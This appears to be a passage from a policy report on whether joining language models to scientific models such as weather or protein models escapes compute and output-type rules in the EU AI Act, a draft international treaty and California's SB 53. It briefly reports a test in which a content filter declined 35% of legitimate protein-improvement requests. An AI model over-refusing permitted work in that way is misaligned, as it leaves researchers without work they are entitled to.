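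Defenders of the exemption can reply that the scientific model hasn't changed, and that any general ability belongs to the language model, which a regulator can restrict directly. The Zephyrus results support this, since even perfect forecasts did not make the agent better at hard questions. The Rosetta agent supports it too. Rosetta is not a neural network, and a rule that treated a scientific program as general AI because an agent can run it would cover most scientific software. If the aim is to limit general AI, tool calling does little to weaken the exemption.

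The reply is weaker if the aim is to keep dangerous biology away from people without expertise, because the agent may supply the expertise they lack. But the language model can still be used to control access. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, asked 15 language models to run protein-design software on tasks with possible harmful uses. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every task.

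The other eight, four of which have public weights, attempted at least some of them. Those four generally did worse than the best closed models, but their developers can't add new safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. Refusals also block legitimate work. In tests by Seo and colleagues, the content filter on Claude Opus 4.6 declined 35% of the requests to improve a protein.

Controls on the language model also do not limit the scientific model's growth. An adapter usually needs retraining when a developer replaces the scientific model, because the new model's embeddings differ. A wrapper often needs no changes if the inputs and outputs stay the same. Each larger model trained under the exemption could therefore become available through an existing agent as soon as its developer releases it.

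## How existing and proposed rules would treat a joined system

The European Union's AI Act would probably cover a joined system, mainly because the Act usually already covers the language model inside it. A developer who joins two existing models would rarely take on the duties of a model provider. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, nearly all the published retrofits would need neither permission nor a report.

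### What the European Commission's guidelines cover

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which show "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That wording is vague, so the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give developers the simpler test described earlier. A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text.

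A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Further duties, such as safety evaluations and incident reports, apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

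These rules don't limit training, so a developer whose model falls outside the criterion avoids only paperwork and the possibility of a systemic-risk designation.

The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if it can in fact do a wide range of them. The guidelines include several examples of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP:

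- A model that only transcribes speech generates text, so it meets the criterion, but it is too narrow to be general-purpose.
- A model that only plays chess fails the criterion and is also narrow.
- A model that only simulates weather or other physical systems is out of scope for the same two reasons.

A weather model is therefore out of scope both because it is narrow and because it doesn't produce language. Adding language removes only the second reason.

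The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

The criterion appears not to have changed since 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, but the update lists no change to the definition of a general-purpose model and still gives the 10²³ figure. It dates the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*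 (2025) to 2026, which could suggest a new version, but the official page for the guidelines gives 18 July 2025.

### A weather model that can answer in text

Suppose a company trains a weather model with 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the Commission's example, and then joins it to the 8-billion-weight language model from the cost estimates, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The weather model's status depends on whether the law treats the result as one model or as a system containing two models.

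When a language model calls a weather model as a tool, the result is clearly a system. The language model was already general-purpose, and the weather model still only produces maps. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the law firm CMS, discusses a company that puts someone else's general-purpose model into a chatbot under its own brand. That company is the provider of an AI system, a separate legal role with its own duties.

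The answer is less clear when a trained adapter connects the models, because the encoder, adapter and language model run as a single network and the Commission says it interprets "model" broadly. If the three count as one model, that model meets the criterion, because it generates text and contains weights that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train.

Whether the joined model is general in practice depends on how the company trained it. A frozen language model can still write essays and code, so the joined model can too. If the company retrained every weight on weather questions until the model could do nothing else, the result would be more like the speech transcriber. But specialising a model isn't enough to take it out of scope. According to an older question-and-answer page from the European Commission, a model can be general-purpose even if its developer tuned it for tasks in one domain.

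If the joined system is treated as one model, attaching a language model brings the weather model into scope. But all the generality that brings it into scope comes from the language model, so a company can't use the weather example to release a chatbot without the usual documentation.

The Act applies only once someone supplies a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. A person who downloads two models and joins them at home therefore has no duties as a model provider, however capable the joined system is.

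### Whether the two models' compute adds up

Under its guidelines, the European Commission counts the compute used to train existing weights when a developer creates a model by merging or integrating them. This rule seems to cover a frozen weather encoder inside a larger network.

The rule applies to "cumulative" compute, the measure used for the 10²⁵ FLOP systemic-risk threshold. For the 10²³ FLOP criterion, the Commission counts compute that contributed directly to updating the model's weights, and it doesn't say how to treat weights from two sources. This gap makes little difference because training the 8-billion-weight language model took more than 10²³ FLOP by itself.

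At the higher threshold, adding the compute would give:

10²⁴ + 5.8 × 10²³ + 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a sixth of 10²⁵, and the retrofit contributes almost nothing to it. A stronger language model would bring the total closer to 10²⁵. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) draft treaty, estimates that training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would reach 10²⁵ if the scientific model joined to it had used another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five times the compute of the largest ESM3.

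If scientific models grow that much, a developer could cross the systemic-risk threshold by joining two models that are each below it. The developer could still argue that the joined model falls short of the most advanced models. A test showing that it performs no better on general tasks than the language model alone would be good evidence for this.

The Commission gives starting a new model from existing weights as an example of integrating those weights. LOGOS, which generates molecules and proteins, started from a language model, so its developers would have to count the language model's original training compute as well as their own toward the systemic-risk threshold.

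### When the one-third test applies

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The formulas from the cost estimates show how much training that is. Let *P* be the number of weights in the language model, *D* the number of tokens in its original training, and *d* the number of tokens in the retrofit. With full fine-tuning, the retrofit passes the test if

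6*Pd* > ⅓ × 6*PD*, so *d* > *D*/3

If the language model is frozen or the developer uses LoRA, each token takes only 4*P*, so the condition becomes

4*Pd* > ⅓ × 6*PD*, so *d* > *D*/2

For a language model trained on 12 trillion tokens, a retrofit would need more than 4 trillion tokens with full fine-tuning, or 6 trillion with a frozen model. The small retrofit uses 500 million tokens. Evolla, the largest published retrofit in this report, used about 150 billion words of text, and its developers would have had to train on all of it about 40 times to reach 6 trillion.

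The test could apply to a retrofit in two unusual situations. One is when the developer doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. The limit is then a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, unless the original model has systemic risk. Evolla's training, at 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, would exceed that limit. This situation should be rare, because anyone who knows a language model's number of weights and training tokens can estimate its compute with the 6*PD* rule.

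The modification could also exceed the limit if the Commission counted the scientific model's training as part of it. The weather model in the example took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is five times the limit for the 8-billion-weight language model. For a language model with 70 billion weights trained on the same number of tokens, the limit would be 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the same weather model would fall below it. The wording of the guidelines doesn't favour this reading, since the company trained its model to forecast weather, not to modify a language model.

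The test applies to the scientific model only if that model is already general-purpose. A large retrofit of the smallest ESM3 would take more compute than the model's original training, but that wouldn't make the developer a provider.

The European Commission set the compute threshold high so that most fine-tuning would bring no new duties. A developer who crosses it has to document only the modification and its training data. The threshold is also only a guide to whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so an official could depart from it for a retrofit with an unusually large effect. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, later guidance from the EU's AI Office also considers how much control the modifier has over the resulting system.

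### The draft treaty's compute limits

The draft treaty has a different aim, which is to stop anyone building an AI far more capable than humans. It would ban some training outright. Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly enough to include fine-tuning, so a retrofit that trains an adapter counts as one. The draft has four relevant limits:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report a training run in advance, hand over the code and data for inspection, and get approval from US and Chinese inspectors.
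- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model is illegal.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is illegal.
- Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility.

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would take, so it chose low limits. The lower limit on further training exists because governments can't take back models that are already public, but may be able to stop large modifications to them.

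The table compares the retrofits with these limits. The last column assumes 16 H100s, the most that a developer could connect without monitoring, running at 40% of peak speed.

| Training run | FLOP | Treatment under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small retrofit | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | No report | 50 minutes |
| Prot2Text-V2 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | No report | 5 hours |
| Large retrofit | 4.2 × 10²¹ | No report | 8 days |
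| Evolla, one pass | 4.8 × 10²² | Report and approval | 3 months |
| Largest ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without an exemption | 5 years |

The small retrofit uses less than a five-hundredth of the compute that would require a report, and the large retrofit is also below that threshold. The earlier estimate assumed 64 H100s for two days, which would need a monitored facility, but a developer could avoid chip monitoring by using 16 H100s and accepting a slower run. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, just enough for the 1.1 terabytes the model takes up during full fine-tuning.

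Evolla is the only published retrofit in this report that would need approval, and three passes through its text would take it over the 10²³ limit. A developer who accepted a somewhat less accurate system could stay far below every limit.

MIRI is more pessimistic about secret training. It estimates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is correct only if the chips run at their full theoretical speed.

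### Exemptions by activity

The draft allows case-by-case exemptions for activities such as medical technology, but none based on output type. An exempt project could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP only with the body's oversight. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty describes such projects as specialised training runs for narrow purposes.

This arrangement has the same weakness as an exemption by output type if it covers only the original training. Suppose the technical body lets a laboratory train a protein model with 10²⁵ FLOP for drug discovery, and inspectors watch the run and approve the result. The laboratory then attaches a public language model in a training run that takes less than 10²⁰ FLOP. This second run would need no oversight, because the draft expressly allows runs below 10²² FLOP without it and applies the limits to each training run, not to the total compute behind a joined system.

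The draft's research rules could fill part of the gap. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, but not research on specific applications. A method for making a chatbot better at describing proteins would probably be allowed. If attaching a very large protein model improved a chatbot's general reasoning, developing that method further could be illegal. But a laboratory might discover the improvement only after it had built the system.

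An exemption that was meant to survive retrofits would need conditions that settle several points:

- **What counts as attachment.** Training an adapter clearly should. The condition should also cover scientific training that starts from a language model's weights, since LOGOS gained from doing this. Including tool calls would affect almost every use of scientific software by an AI agent.
- **The size of the run.** The condition has to apply below 10²² FLOP, because almost every retrofit is that small.
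- **Who is bound.** A promise from the original developer doesn't bind a stranger who downloads the weights.
- **What happens afterwards.** Attachment could end the exemption, require a new safety assessment or simply require a report.

The hardest part is enforcing a condition on attaching a language interface, because inspectors who monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s won't notice one chip running overnight. The condition would therefore work only if the developer kept the weights private or released them only to people whom inspectors could check. Once the weights are public, the condition depends on voluntary compliance.

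### California's "generality of output"

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, doesn't name any type of output. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Its main duties apply to developers of "frontier models", foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer.

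Because the definition doesn't require human language, a large protein model could arguably count as general. But the definition refers to what a model is "designed" to do, while the Commission's test is based on what a model can do. Under the definition, a company could say that it designed its joined system only to answer questions about weather, even if the language model inside can also write legal contracts.

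This difference is theoretical for now because the compute threshold is more than 90 times the training compute of the largest ESM3 model. Even Evolla's retrofit would add less than 0.1% of the threshold. A scientific model would come under the law's main duties only if it were far larger than ESM3, or if a regulator counted it together with a language model already close to the threshold.

### Is language the right criterion?

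The European Commission has a good case for treating language as a sign of generality. The joined systems with frozen language models get all their ability in unrelated subjects from the language model, and in Calpha, whose language model was retrained, that ability declined. It is also easy to check whether a system outputs language.

But a model doesn't have to be general to be dangerous. Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that chatbots may help more people attempt a biological attack, while specialist biological models could make the worst attacks more severe. A model could do the latter without producing any English. Qureshi and colleagues also think that ESM3 could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier, and that its developers should have to assess and reduce that risk.

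If Hopkins and Qureshi and colleagues are right, their objection holds whether retrofitting an adapter costs $35 or $35 million. A trained biologist could use a dangerous protein model without an adapter, and the model would still escape the rules.

The size of this risk is disputed. Qureshi and colleagues cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world danger. Qureshi and colleagues based their own assessment of ESM3 on its documentation and their judgement, and did not test how much the model helps anyone.

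#### Bringing biological models into scope

One of two ways Hopkins suggests for the EU to cover biological models without changing the law is to treat protein and DNA sequences as "language", since the guidelines don't specify human language. This reading seems strained. The Commission singled out language because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and Qureshi and colleagues take this to mean human language. A chess game is also a string of symbols with its own rules, but the Commission lists chess models as out of scope.

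Hopkins's other suggestion is stronger. The Commission already accepts that a model can be general-purpose without meeting the criterion, and ESM3 can generate protein sequences, predict structures and label functions. The AI Act doesn't specify whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough. One of its introductory paragraphs supports a broad reading, since it counts models as general if they have at least a billion weights and are trained on a large amount of data in the usual way. The Commission's example of a model of physical systems supports a narrower one.

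Hopkins also argues that biological models should count as general because they work well in combination, with one model's output serving as another's input. They do work well together, but an AI agent can combine almost any programs, including a weather model and a calendar, so being easy to combine doesn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

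- The Commission could classify ESM3 as general-purpose under the existing definition and then designate it as a systemic risk.
- It could revise the guidelines by dropping the language requirement or adding a test for generality within a field.
- The EU could amend the Act so that a model can be a systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- It could use other laws, such as export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

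Dropping the language requirement would still leave out the version of ESM3 that Qureshi and colleagues are most concerned about. They focus on the smallest version because anyone can download it, but according to its developers' figures, it took well under 10²³ FLOP to train. Only the largest version would meet a criterion based on compute alone, so a rule covering the smallest would have to be based on what it can do.

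A retrofit could also make a biological model easier to regulate. At present, the Commission can't designate ESM3 as a systemic risk unless it counts as general-purpose. If the developer joined it to a language model and released the result as one model, the joined model would probably meet that condition. The Commission could then consider designating it, and the Act's list of relevant factors mentions biological sequences. To avoid this, the developer could release the protein model without an interface and leave users to add one.

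#### Reassessing a model when it gains language

Defenders of an output-based exemption can accept that retrofits are cheap and still argue that the exemption works. They can say that a weather model should be regulated more lightly while it produces only weather maps, and that if someone attaches a language model, a regulator can assess the joined system. The low cost of conversion is then no more of a loophole than the low cost of turning a van into a minibus, provided that the owner has to register the change.

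This answer works well for rules that apply when a company releases or sells a product. The EU's approach is already close to it, since the joined system would itself have to meet the criterion. The main gaps are systems that are never put on the market and modifications that stay below the one-third threshold.

Reassessing the joined system works poorly for a ban on training. Such a ban is meant to stop certain models from existing, but by the time a regulator does this, the large scientific model already exists. If the combination proved dangerous, the regulator could forbid the developer from using it but couldn't reverse the training. MIRI likewise argues for limiting compute in advance because it may be impossible to contain a dangerous model after someone has trained it. An exemption from a training ban therefore has to be safe even if the scientific model later gains a language interface.

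### Comparing the remedies

#### Counting the joined compute

A regulator could add up the compute of both models and apply the limit to the total. This is simple, and it would stop a developer from splitting one large project into two smaller ones. But the total is a poor measure of what the joined system can do, because an adapter passes on only part of what the scientific model has learned.

Under the draft treaty, this method would also prohibit minor additions to some models that everyone is free to use. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hospital that attached even a tiny X-ray encoder to it would create a system above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit and break the law. Counting only compute spent after the treaty took effect would avoid this. The total would then consist mostly of the scientific model's own training compute, so the rule would in effect limit large scientific models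 that someone attaches to a language model.

#### Testing what the system can do

Testing addresses the concern more directly than compute or output type does. The European Commission says it may use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A regulator could test whether a joined system is better at general reasoning than the language model alone, and whether people without training can use it for specialist tasks they couldn't do before.

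A regulator could require the developer of a large scientific model to attach a public language model and test the result before releasing the weights. A small retrofit costs at most about $26,000, or little more than 1% of what the largest ESM3 model would cost in rented compute. This low cost partly addresses the usual objection that a regulator can test a model only after someone has trained it, because developers could repeat the test at intermediate stages of training and stop if general abilities improved.

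A poor result wouldn't prove that the scientific model was safe to release. Another team might build a better adapter, write better training text or use a stronger language model a year later. The test should therefore include tool calling and further training, and the regulator would need to leave a margin for later improvements.

#### Licence and access conditions

A developer could release a scientific model under a licence that forbids attaching it to a language model. This would deter companies, which have reputations and assets to lose, but not someone working in private. It would also conflict with open-source release, because the Commission's guidelines require an open-source licence to let anyone modify the model. The guidelines do allow proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses.

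Keeping the weights private is more effective. EvolutionaryScale's online service for the larger versions of ESM3 includes safety filters, according to Qureshi and colleagues. Outsiders can still connect an AI agent to such a service, but the company can check requests and block suspicious customers. However, private weights also prevent scientists from inspecting the model, adapting it or running it on confidential data.

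#### Regulating the language model

The remaining option is to regulate only the language model, not the scientific model. The AI Act already covers most capable language models, and the draft treaty would stop anyone from training much stronger ones. Developers can also train language models to refuse dangerous requests, as several models did in the tests of protein-design agents. This approach needs no special rule for adapters or tool calls, because every joined system includes a language model.

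This approach works best if the aim is to limit general AI, since the language model supplies most of a joined system's general ability. It would fail if a very large scientific model turned out to make an ordinary language model much more capable. It also does little about dangerous biology, because public language models can already operate many scientific tools and specialists don't need a language model. To address that risk, regulators would have to control the biological model itself, whatever its output type.
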